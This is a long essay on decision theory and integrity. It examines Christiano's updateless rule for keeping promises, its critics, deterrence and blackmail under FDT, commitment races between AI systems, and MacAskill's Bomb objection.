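Maya takes into account the harm that would have followed if Rosa hadn't confided in her, even though Rosa did. Christiano explains that he imagines the world in which the other person kept quiet, asks how bad that would have been, and decides as if he didn't yet know which world he was in. He is applying updateless reasoning to each relationship separately.

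Imagining that world fully can give a different answer from adding one more loss to the list. Suppose the tip were worth 30 to Maya's friend. Adding up the columns gives 30 − 2 − 20, or 8, in favour of telling him. But if Rosa had kept quiet, Maya would have had nothing to tell, so the 30 would disappear too. Being someone who keeps such secrets is then worth 20, compared with nothing for being someone who passes them on. UDT supports keeping the secret. Christiano calls his simple statement an approximation and refers readers to UDT for the confusing cases.

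The rule also requires keeping commitments in some cases where FDT doesn't. The two agree in the desert case, because pretending that the driver knows whether the agent would pay is like facing a driver who never makes a mistake. But if the driver chose his passengers by their boots, an FDT agent wouldn't pay him. A follower of Christiano's rule would, because she pretends he knew she would pay or not. She would also hand over the dying man's property as she had promised, although he had no way to tell whether she would. So the rule needs a justification for pretending that people know more than they do.

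### Where expectations come from

Christiano points out that people base their expectations of him on their experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, reasoning about what he might do, and what his words and body language reveal about his character. These influences must "in some sense" add up to 100%, he writes. He thinks nearly all of them give him a reason to act with integrity, so pretending instead that his choice influences everyone's opinion of him should lead to basically the same decisions.

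He adds that some of these reasons apply only because he uses UDT instead of CDT. He doesn't say which ones do, but we can work that out.

| What others go by | How your choice is connected to it | Does it count under CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of you | They remember it the next time | Yes |
| Your reputation | Others hear about it | Yes |
| Experience of people like you | It affects how they treat those people | Yes, if you care about those people |
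| Experience of people like you | Those people tend to choose as you do | No, this needs EDT or UDT |
| Reasoning about you | Their reasoning partly reproduces yours | No, this needs FDT or UDT |
| Reading your character | What you are disposed to do shows | Only as a reason to acquire the disposition beforehand |

Under CDT, then, Tom's decision to lend the van drops out of Maya's calculation on moving day.

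Even with UDT, it's doubtful that Maya's choice has full influence over Tom's opinion of her just because the sources of that opinion add up to 100%. The total means that nothing else shaped his opinion, but some or all of it might have been the same if she had chosen differently. Suppose 40% of his trust comes from her pleasant manner, which she would have had either way. Her choice then accounts for at most the other 60%. Christiano partly allows for this, since he counts a reading of someone's character only to the extent that it is unbiased.

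Christiano's argument works better than one might expect when people base their trust on experience. Suppose Tom's trust in Maya is the average of how she behaved on the last 20 occasions. One broken promise moves the average by only a twentieth, but it stays in the average for the next 20 occasions, so its total effect is the same as if it had completely settled his opinion on one occasion. A follower of CDT can accept all of this. But the result depends on Maya and Tom having 20 more dealings with about as much at stake, which they won't have if Tom is moving to another continent.

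Tom might instead judge Maya by the last 1,000 things that people like her did. Her act then shifts each of the next 1,000 judgments by a thousandth, which again adds up to one full judgment, but nearly all of those judgments are about other people. Maya should count the whole effect if she is impartial, but she can ignore almost all of it if she is selfish.

The rule can give the right answer even if the total is well below 100%. If Maya's choice accounts for a fraction *s* of Tom's trust, she should subtract 30*s* instead of 30. Staying away gains her 4 in the ordinary calculation, so she should help as long as *s* is above 4/30, or about 13%. For Rosa's secret the figure is 15%. Full influence matters only when breaking faith would gain nearly as much as the trust was worth. The pretence will therefore seldom give Maya the wrong answer when she has gained a lot from being trusted, even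 though the 100% argument doesn't justify it as a literal estimate.

### When nobody is likely to find out

Christiano accepts that the reasons in his list would not apply if it were certain that no one would ever learn what he did, and the people affected knew nothing about him or anyone like him. But he denies that such a case is a good guide to ordinary life. He thinks the disadvantages of bad behaviour stay large until the chance of discovery is very close to zero and then drop sharply, rather than shrinking in proportion to that chance. So even someone who would cheat in perfect secrecy should not necessarily cheat when discovery is merely unlikely.

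Christiano imagines that Bob treats Alice badly and that she has either a 50% or a 5% chance of detecting it. Suppose Bob gains 3 by cheating Alice, and she withdraws trust worth 10 to him if she detects it. With a 50% chance of detection, his expected loss is 5, so he shouldn't cheat. With a 5% chance, his expected loss is only 0.5, so he should. But if Alice reacts ten times as strongly when her chance of detection is 5%, his expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so he shouldn't cheat then either.

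Christiano gives three reasons to expect a reaction about ten times as strong. One is that Alice may be trying to deter Bob. If she will catch him a tenth as often, she needs ten times the penalty to deter him equally, although Christiano grants that she may hold back if large penalties would harm her disproportionately. This argument shows why a stronger reaction would be useful to Alice, but she can choose the right penalty only if she knows how likely Bob was to get away with it. A reader of *Integrity for consequentialists* objected that people can rarely tell what chance of being caught a wrongdoer expected, and that their anger doesn't depend much on it.

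Another reason is that Alice has less evidence about behaviour that usually stays hidden, so each piece counts for more. If there have been 200 occasions of each kind, she will have learned what happened on about 100 of the easily detected ones and 10 of the hidden ones. One new case then moves her average about nine times as much for the hidden kind. This holds only if she judges the two kinds separately, because if she lumps them together, a new case of either kind moves her opinion by the same amount. If she began with an opinion of Bob equal in weight to 10 cases of each kind, the ratio falls to about five.

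Finally, Christiano thinks people are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when he probably won't get caught, because they take this as better evidence of his real character. Many people do seem to react this way. But someone who cheats at a 50% risk of getting caught would presumably also cheat at a 5% risk, while plenty of people who cheat at 5% wouldn't at 50%. So the riskier act should be the worse sign about Bob. In Christiano's favour, an act that Bob expected to hide suggests that his good behaviour in public was partly for show, and Alice may have to discount a lot of it.

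These reasons make a stronger reaction likely, but they don't show that it would be tenfold. With a fivefold reaction, Bob's expected loss would be 2.5, and he would cheat for a gain of 3. Alice also can't withdraw more trust than she has given. If all her trust is worth 80 to Bob, she can keep his expected loss at 5 only while the chance of discovery is above about 6%. At 1%, he can expect to lose at most 0.8. The curve still has roughly the shape that Christiano describes, but opportunities to cheat with a 1% risk of discovery are fairly common, and they lie on the steep part of the curve.

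Christiano also replies that his reasons would all disappear only in a case that was extreme in every respect at once. Even if nobody can observe the act, people may have judged his character beforehand or have some idea of how he reasons.

If full integrity is best for everyone together, Christiano is happy to adopt it even when he calculates that slightly less would be best for him, because he gives up little to do good for the people around him. Full integrity also saves him the effort of working out when he can get away with less, and it fits the emotions people already have about honour. An impartial agent hardly needs the argument about doing good for others, because she already counts what is best for everyone.

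### The limits he sets

Under Christiano's rule, a promise is one consideration among others and can be outweighed. He considered firmer rules such as "my word is inviolable", but thinks they are too demanding, since the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thinks such rules leave too much out, because someone who keeps only to the literal content of her word is not much better as an ally than someone with no scruples. He wants to be a person others are predictably glad to have dealt with, which can mean doing favours he never promised.

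Christiano also says he will probably lie if someone asks him a question and even declining to answer would reveal what he wants to hide. One reader suggested declining some harmless questions as well, so that a refusal reveals nothing. That looks like the better policy if such questions come up often enough, and Christiano's own rule supports it, because people who know he lies in these cases will trust his answers less.

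The rule breaks down when taken literally in a game where two people win by naming the same number between 1 and 20. If a player picked 17 and pretended that the other player therefore knew the number, the first player would be certain of winning, even though two people picking at random match only one time in 20. Christiano says he wouldn't reason this way. The pretence is meant to approximate what the other player expects, and here the other player has no evidence about the choice on which to base an expectation.

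In a comment looking back over about six years, Christiano wrote that he still broadly endorsed the essay, but had come to think that consequences weren't the only standard for judging such principles. He thought some of his attempts to justify moral intuitions by their consequences had involved "motivated cognition and philosophical error". Yet he found the consequentialist arguments somewhat stronger than before, partly because he had more sympathy for the idea that one's choices are evidence about the choices of similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe. He was less sure about the whole subject and more hesitant about retaliation, but he still called integrity an unusually robust conclusion.

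### Hoffman's reply

The rule gives weight to what everyone would think, including people whose opinions shouldn't count. In *Taking integrity literally*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman agrees with Christiano about keeping one's word but illustrates this problem with the example of a woman hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If her neighbours knew she was the kind of person who hides Jews, they would stop cooperating with her and might well search her attic.

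Christiano had answered, in a comment that Hoffman quotes, that she need only imagine her neighbours learning that she would act subversively *if* she were a dissident, rather than learning that she is one. Hoffman replies that even this is dangerous for a Nazi regime to know about someone, since such regimes distrust anybody with principles of her own, including people who agree with them. He concludes that the rule is "too leaky", because a group can pressure her to do almost anything by treating it as a sign of trustworthiness, and a violent enough gang can make her give up her principles.

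Hoffman argues that the neighbours' disappointment should have practical weight, because they are dangerous, but little or no moral weight. Christiano's rule can't separate the two. A consequentialist can answer that the rule will often give the right verdict here anyway, because saving a family matters far more than pleasing the neighbours, but I don't think that fully meets the objection. Hoffman suspects that the answer is to distinguish the parts of a relationship where people are trying to inform each other from those where they are trying to conceal things, but he doesn't turn this into a rule.

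He also thinks people do better to train general habits than to work out case by case when to be honest. He applies this to Immanuel Kant's example of a murderer at the door who asks where his intended victim is. An honest person might slam the door, shout or fight. If a lie occurs to her, that's fine, but she shouldn't try to become someone to whom lies come easily.

Hoffman thinks integrity of character includes keeping your beliefs separate from your wishes. He used to underestimate how late he would be, and improved by picturing what would happen on his current plan instead of what he hoped would happen. Similarly, Maya may fully intend to help Tom at noon and still let him down because she wanted to believe she could finish everything else by then. Pretending that Tom knows what kind of person she is won't help if she is wrong about it herself.

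### Trusting people who calculate

Another worry is that others will trust someone less if her honesty rests on a calculation. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient to save several others, because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob wouldn't either, but only because discovery would do too much damage to him and to the reputation of consequentialism. Most people would presumably rather have Andrew operate on them, since Bob might misjudge the risk of discovery or, worse, correctly see that there is none.

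The post therefore recommends that consequentialists acquire some side constraints, which are limits on their actions that they keep without weighing them against results. The gain in trust has to outweigh the loss from sometimes passing up the best act, and the change has to be nearly irrevocable, or others will expect a good enough argument to undo it.

Bob as described isn't following Christiano's rule. If he were, he would decide as if every patient had known in advance whether he would kill when nobody could find out. No patient would have come to him knowing that he would, so he wouldn't kill even with no risk of discovery. The post accepts that integrity may be a solution, but notes that people could still doubt he would keep to it once he met an argument against it. Christiano's own history is mildly reassuring, since he went on trying to act with integrity after changing his mind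 about much of the justification.

Side constraints have their own difficulties, which readers of the post raised. The post doesn't explain how someone could irrevocably give herself a constraint, or prove to others that she had done so. A consequentialist might instead pretend to have one. One reader suggested that emotions reveal whether a constraint is real, since a person who abhors lying gets angry when someone lies to her, while a calculating person merely disapproves. Another replied that consequentialists can be just as upset by the harm that lying does.

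Some experimental evidence suggests that people try to look uncalculating. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Moshe Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments with economic games. In one, players chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, and in the other the researchers measured how long players spent considering the cost. They concluded that people cooperate without calculating to signal that others can trust them. However, FORRT's atlas of replications records one attempt to repeat the work, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and lists it as failed. The surgeons are still more persuasive than the experiments. In any case, Christiano says he usually skips the calculation and just tries to act with integrity, so he may not look very calculating to the people he deals with.

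Nikhil Venkatesh (2021), in *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, doubts that a single consequentialist does much harm to trust. If everyone broke promises whenever that did more good, people might stop accepting them. But most people who rely on promises never rely on the consequentialist's promises and have no idea what she thinks about morality. He compares her to one of several adults around a frozen pond when a child falls through the ice. It would be disastrous if they all went to help, because the ice would break, but if nobody else is going, she should. Likewise, a politician who is always ready to break a promise might rise further and use her power to relieve a great deal of poverty.

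That is a good reply to the claim that she would damage the general practice of promising, but it is much weaker against the surgeons' case, which depends on whether patients trust Bob in particular. Venkatesh grants that his politician couldn't make sincere promises and that the people who do rely on her might trust her less. She would have to build her career on allies who can't tell, or never ask, what she would do once she no longer needed them.

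## Threats, blackmail and commitments not worth keeping

An FDT agent pays the driver because he would probably have left her in the desert if she were someone who refuses to pay. The same reasoning seems to apply to threats. If a hostile country will attack unless it expects her to strike back, she may have a reason to be someone who strikes back, and perhaps even to strike back after an attack, when retaliating will achieve nothing.

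Promises and threats both announce an act that will be against the speaker's interests when the time comes. If a promise works, the other person does his part and the speaker then has to do hers. She has to carry out a threat only if it fails, because once the other person gives way she has nothing left to do.

### Intending to retaliate

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes a nation that can probably prevent a devastating surprise attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Actually retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

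He concludes that, with so much at stake, it can be right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. This contradicts the common principle that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. He also thinks that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, because she knows she would have decisive reasons not to carry it out. To prevent the attack, she might first have to make herself a worse person, much as Parfit's man had to take a drug before he could resist the robber.

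Some invented figures show why the intention is attractive. Suppose peace is worth 100, an unanswered attack 20, and an attack followed by retaliation 0. The chance of an attack is 30% if the nation doesn't intend to retaliate and 5% if it does. The nation's expected value is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 without the intention and 0.95 × 100 = 95 with it. The intention is worth having as long as it brings the chance of an attack below 24%. But once an attack has happened, retaliating lowers the value of the outcome from 20 to 0.

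In 1984, Gauthier drew a bolder conclusion than Kavka. He argued that intending to retaliate is rational when the intention has the best expected results, and that if the intention is rational, so is carrying it out, as MacIntosh explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991). Anthony Kenny reasoned in the opposite direction, arguing that because retaliating is wrong, intending to retaliate is wrong too. David Lewis discusses both arguments in *Devil's bargains and the real world*.

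An FDT agent would agree with the early Gauthier if the attacker decides whether to attack by predicting her response, and predicts it accurately enough to produce these figures. Even after the attack, she would compare 95 with 76 and retaliate. The figures can measure everyone's good, so an impartial agent could also choose to retaliate, even though the people she would kill are innocent. Anyone who finds that appalling has a reason to ask whether the argument for paying the driver also justifies retaliating.

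### Gauthier's change of mind

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier decided that the case for keeping assurances doesn't extend to carrying out failed threats. He compares the farmers who help each other with the harvest with two who share a lane to the public road. One needs the lane whether or not his neighbour helps maintain it, so the neighbour plans to stop helping and leave him all the work. The farmer threatens to stop too, although he would rather maintain the lane alone than see it fall apart.

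The table applies Gauthier's test for promises to both cases. The test compares keeping one's word with never having given it. Higher numbers mean the farmer prefers that outcome.

| | If he had said nothing | If he keeps his word | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promised help, and the neighbour has helped him | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| He threatened to abandon the lane, and the neighbour has stopped helping anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 |

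Keeping the promise leaves him with 2 instead of 1, so he should help. Carrying out the threat leaves him with 0 instead of 1, so he should go on maintaining the lane. Carrying out a single failed threat will normally fail the test whatever the exact numbers, because Gauthier counts something as a threat here only if carrying it out would be worse for the person making it than giving way. A farmer who knows this can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier therefore accepted that his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken.

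Gauthier supports the distinction by asking what each farmer has learned. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer who made the promise has got what he wanted from it. If the neighbour ignores the threat, the farmer who made it learns that this was a mistake, however sensible it looked at the time. Gauthier doubts that carrying out the threat, knowing this, could serve the farmer's aims.

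But the test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while working alone is worth 5. Promising to help whatever happens is worth 6.4 to him in advance, so he would like to make that promise. If he is unlucky, though, keeping it leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so by the test he may break it. The neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if she helps and he doesn't, and 9 if she works alone. A promise he will keep only when he is lucky is worth 8 to her, which is less than she gets by working alone, so she turns it down.

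Gauthier's answer is to let agents adopt policies and judge each act by whether the whole policy has left them better off. A policy of promising to return help could then support the farmer's promise even when he is unlucky. The same test can also support some threats. If a firm has gained 50 because its rivals fear a price war, and then has to fight one that costs 20, it is still 30 better off than it would have been without its policy of threatening one, so it should fight. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring disaster on the agent herself. No policy could make up for that loss, so he thinks a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat.

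Gauthier's revision avoids a terrible conclusion, but it weakens his complaint that Parfit's view stops a rational farmer from making a useful promise. He now admits that a rational agent may be unable to make an apocalyptic threat even when only that threat would save her. A defender of CDT can reply that every theory of rationality sometimes prevents its followers from making useful commitments, and that the farmer's promise is one more example.

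### Whether to pay a blackmailer

Gauthier suspects that threats would be pointless in a world of fully rational people, because the rational response might be a policy of resisting them. Schwarz discusses a case in which Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy considers demanding hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out and both of them suffer. Paying is better for him, and Stormy knows this, so she demands the money. If she knew that he had a policy of refusing, she would not make the demand.

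In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program herself once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim has just received her letter.

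CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because she compares the policies of paying and refusing. The blackmailer starts the program and gets $1,000 if her policy is to pay, but starts it only by mistake if her policy is to refuse.

| Chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay | Value of the policy of paying | Value of the policy of refusing |
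|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | −$1,000 | −$900 |
| 0.1% | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.11% | −$1,000 | −$1,100 |
| 1% | −$1,000 | −$10,000 |

So an FDT agent refuses only if the chance of this mistake is below 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she would pay at 0.011%, which looks like a slip for 0.11%.) She would pay a blackmailer who, like the driver in the desert, was wrong about one time in a hundred.

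To see why refusing requires such accuracy, let *c* be the payment and *D* the damage if the secret comes out. If the blackmailer targets payers with probability *g* and refusers with probability *e*, a payer expects to lose *gc* and a refuser *eD*, so refusing is better when *e*/*g* < *c*/*D*. With these figures, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is more than a thousand times as likely to target a payer as a refuser. The hitchhiker's case required far less accuracy because paying cost her little and being predictable saved her life, whereas here refusing is ruinous and being predictable saves only $1,000.

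This blackmailer may still be careful enough, because she has as much to lose as her victim. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 otherwise, so she should start the program only when she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. If payers and refusers are equally common and her confidence is well founded, she will target payers more than a thousand times as often as refusers, and refusing is the better policy. But a blackmailer who loses nothing by publishing can threaten everyone at no risk, and an FDT agent would pay her.

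Schwarz strengthens the objection by cutting the payment to $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain she will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane to accept ruin rather than pay. She has already been blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it, even though a blackmailer who could predict her refusal would probably have left her alone. If ruin costs her $1,000,000, FDT requires her to refuse only when the blackmailer is more than a million times as likely to target payers as refusers, so hardly any real victim would be in this position. That makes the case less worrying in practice, but it doesn't answer Schwarz, who objects to refusing even when the predictor is that good. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

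By Gauthier's test, the victim should pay too. If she had never adopted a policy of refusing, she would have lost $1, whereas sticking to the policy now costs her $1,000,000. The hitchhiker passes the test because she would have died if she weren't someone who pays. The victim who refuses gets nothing in return, like the agent who gives Omega $100 after the coin lands tails. So someone can think that the hitchhiker should pay the driver without thinking that the victim should refuse the blackmailer.

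Another dilemma in the same paper is called blackmail, though the blackmailer doesn't threaten to do anything. A woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. She receives a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay on receiving it, or the house has termites and she won't pay.

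An EDT agent pays, because paying would be strong evidence that her house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If one house in a hundred has termites, both payers and refusers lose an average of $10,000 to them, but payers also lose an average of $990 to the predictor. An EDT agent who compared policies without updating on the letter would refuse as well.

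### Promises obtained by force or fraud

A threat can also extract a promise. Suppose a kidnapper who judges sincerity as well as the driver does releases a woman because she promises to send him $1,000. By Gauthier's test for single promises, she should send the money, because she would have died if she hadn't promised, though many people think such promises don't bind at all.

Whether an FDT agent pays a kidnapper after he releases her depends on how he chose her. If he seizes people at random and kills those he expects to break their word, she is in the same position as the hitchhiker once he has seized her, and she pays. If he seizes only people he expects to pay, she doesn't pay, even if his forecasts are only slightly better than guesses. Either he foresees her refusal and leaves her alone, or he misjudges her, lets her go and gets nothing. Breaking the promise is safer than refusing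 a blackmailer, because the kidnapper gave up his power to hurt her when he released her. An impartial agent, even one who follows CDT, also has a reason not to pay because the money may encourage him to kidnap someone else.

Fraud is easier to deal with. Suppose a buyer promises $100 for a watch, then discovers that the seller lied and the watch is worthless. Paying would leave her worse off than if she had never promised, so Gauthier's test doesn't require her to pay. If the seller had exaggerated but the watch was still worth $120 to her, paying would pass the test. But Gauthier allows that someone may reasonably change his mind on learning that the situation wasn't what he thought when he gave his word, though he leaves the details for later. FDT gives her a reason to refuse to pay even for the $120 watch if the seller lied only because he expected his victims to pay after finding out.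 Christiano's rule supports refusing for a similar reason, since a swindler who knew she would refuse might not have lied to her.

### When both sides commit first

Refusing to pay protects a victim only if the blackmailer's decision depends on what she would do, so he can gain by removing that dependence. Suppose that before he learns anything about his victims, he binds himself to threaten everyone he can and to punish anyone who refuses. Refusing no longer prevents the threat, so an FDT agent pays. She would have done better to bind herself never to pay, provided he learned of it before he bound himself.

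*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when both sides see this. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" for an agent who judges her options only by their expected results, even if someone created those options by acting badly. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they expect this to invite many more. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver wins by throwing his steering wheel out of the window first, but if both do it at once, they crash.

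DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems dividing a contested resource. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems.) Each system can bind a successor to demand 60%, but the other can't verify the commitment until later.

Suppose two agents would otherwise split a resource evenly, but each can secretly commit to demanding 60%. An agent who hasn't committed will accept 40% if it learns that the other has, and if both commit, both get nothing. If the chance that the other has committed is *p*, committing yields an average of 60(1 − *p*) percent of the resource, and waiting yields 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*. Committing is better when *p* is below 0.2. If each commits with a probability of 20%, neither can gain by changing, and they clash 4% of the time. If the demand is 90% instead,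 the break-even probability rises to 80%, and they clash 64% of the time. Each then gets 18% of the resource on average, compared with 50% from an even split.

Good intentions don't remove the danger. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying, but they define it by different standards of fair division. Suppose they are dividing $100, and one has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the system that can use only $50 gets about $33 and the other gets about $67. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, together they demand about $117, and each treats the other as a bully.

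An agent who becomes updateless is still in the race to commit first, because becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, based on what she believes at the time. She has reason to think longer before doing it, but also to do it before others do. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. He accepts that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but replies that an AI system might bind itself much more easily than a person can, by changing its code.

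*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally proposed that an agent could escape outside influence by not simulating others until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now claims only that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

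A reader of DiGiovanni's agenda thinks agents using theories like FDT will solve the problem by sometimes giving in. If a fair share is 50% and the other side demands 60%, an agent can accept with a probability just below five in six. The other side then gets slightly less than 50% on average, so it has no reason to make the demand. Most such encounters still end in a deal. DiGiovanni replies that this deters only a party that knows about the policy when it commits. A party that expected a different policy may already have bound itself to the higher demand.

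DiGiovanni's own proposal is to make clashes less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. One way to do this is with a surrogate goal, an idea that Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Suppose the blackmailer's victim comes to care as much about losing a particular marble as about the publication of her secret, and gives in to threats against the marble exactly as readily. If publication would hurt the blackmailer too, he would rather threaten the marble. If the victim then refuses, she loses only a marble. The blackmailer has no reason to demand more than before. Alternatively, the parties could bargain as usual but agree that, if they are about to fight, they will switch to a less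 harmful outcome that both propose.

Such arrangements still depend on people or machines keeping their commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon, where the other side can detect a breach afterwards. DiGiovanni also warns that parties may demand more once conflict harms them less, and that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. He expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers could rule them out by accident. These methods limit the damage when commitments clash, but they don't remove the incentive to commit first.

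### How far to retaliate

Christiano says that he wouldn't use his rule to justify extreme threats, such as resolving to bomb Moscow after an invasion of Latvia. The rule has him pretend that everyone knows how he would respond, so it might seem that this resolution should prevent the invasion, but he says he can't assume that being arbitrarily vindictive guarantees that nobody will attack. He is willing to retaliate against someone who wronged him expecting no consequences, even if doing so leaves him somewhat worse off, but he is keen to do so only when the wrong also did more harm than good overall.

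These limits make sense if an aggressor may misjudge him or may already have committed himself. When deterrence fails, carrying out a small act of revenge wastes little, but carrying out a nuclear strike is a catastrophe. In the earlier example, if the intention to retaliate cut the chance of an attack only from 30% to 25%, the nation could expect 75 with that intention and 76 without it.

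## Objections to functional decision theory and the replies

An FDT agent who retaliates after a deterrent has failed knowingly makes the outcome worse. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tests this willingness to make an outcome worse in a case that involves no threats, promises or other people.

### The bomb in the left box

In the problem called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but it holds a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to predict her choice. If the simulation took the right box, he put a bomb in the left one. Otherwise he left it empty. He left a note saying that he expected her to take the right box, so he planted the bomb. He was wrong in only one of every trillion trillion predictions. She is the last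 person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box and dies, because she compares policies for what to do when she sees the bomb. Let *L* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death.

1. If her policy is to take the right box, he almost certainly foresees this and plants the bomb, and she loses $100.
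2. If her policy is to take the left box, he almost certainly foresees this and leaves it empty, and she loses nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁴ he is wrong and she burns, so her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × *L*.
3. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy if *L* is below about $10²⁶.

The world economy would need about a trillion years to produce that much. If burning is as bad for her as losing $10 million, she takes the left box even if the predictor is wrong in nearly one of every 100,000 predictions. If he were wrong as often as the driver in the desert, that policy would cost her $100,000 on average, so she would pay the $100 instead.

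Few people would object to the policy in advance, since anyone who crosses a busy road to save a minute accepts a far greater risk of death. MacAskill objects to carrying it out with the bomb in plain view. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the best result.

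Defenders of FDT reply that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out a sensible bet. Suppose a reliable predictor offers to toss a fair coin. If the agent calls it wrongly, he asks her for $1. If she calls it correctly, he gives her $2, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents a toss on average, while one who would refuse gains nothing. But once she has lost, she is certain that paying will leave her a dollar poorer, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should refuse. The same is true of the hitchhiker if her driver never makes mistakes. She knows every relevant fact when she reaches the cash machine, so she should keep the money.

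So the principle can't settle the dispute about promises, because anyone who accepts it has already decided that this hitchhiker shouldn't pay. But someone can reject the principle and still think that taking the bomb is a terrible mistake. Gauthier's test allows this, because the agent who burns, unlike the hitchhiker, has gained nothing from her policy.

In a comment on MacAskill's critique, the researcher Abram Demski compares the agent to a gambler who accepts excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison works for judging the policy, but unlike a gambler who has already lost, the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live.

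Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, notes in another comment that MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulation saw a bomb. If it saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box unless it holds a bomb, so an updateless agent survives. If the simulation saw a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that taking the left box kills her if she is real, and that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, so she should pay for the right box. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai thinks this could be a problem for UDT as a theory for people, who are plausibly selfish in this way.

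*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. In this version, she takes the left box out of loyalty to her earlier self, under the "great commitment".

The case also depends on her believing an astonishing claim about the predictor. Suppose she had thought beforehand that he might be a fraud who planted bombs at random half the time. With *L* at $10 million, taking the left box becomes the worse policy once the chance of fraud exceeds about one in 50,000. An FDT agent with ordinary doubts would therefore pay the $100. This doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that she has no such doubts, but it does mean that FDT is very unlikely ever to lead a real person to take the box with the bomb.

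*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. A hacker locks a company's files only if he predicts it will pay, so a company that never pays loses its files only when he misjudges it. According to the post, critics judge the unlucky case while defenders judge the policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right. This describes the disagreement well but doesn't help an agent who already sees the bomb.

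The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a case closer to a promise in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only the people who he thinks will painfully cut off one of their legs thirty years later, when it will do them no good. After thirty years awake, an FDT agent cuts off her leg, unless losing it is almost as bad for her as never waking would have been.

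Unlike the agent in Bomb, she has gained from her policy, so Gauthier's test seems to support her too. Her position matches the hitchhiker's, except that she has promised nothing and nobody wants the leg. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg must think that the promise or the driver's wish for his money matters, and neither is an FDT agent's reason to pay. A defender of FDT can reply that being awake is worth the loss of a leg. But this case is more awkward than Bomb for anyone who uses FDT to defend keeping promises, because the same reasoning supports both paying the driver and giving up the leg.

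### A father who followed the same theory

An FDT agent also considers how other people who follow FDT would act on its recommendation. Schwarz thinks this leads to even stranger results. In his Procreation case, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well have had none, and the man would rather be miserable than never have existed. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children.

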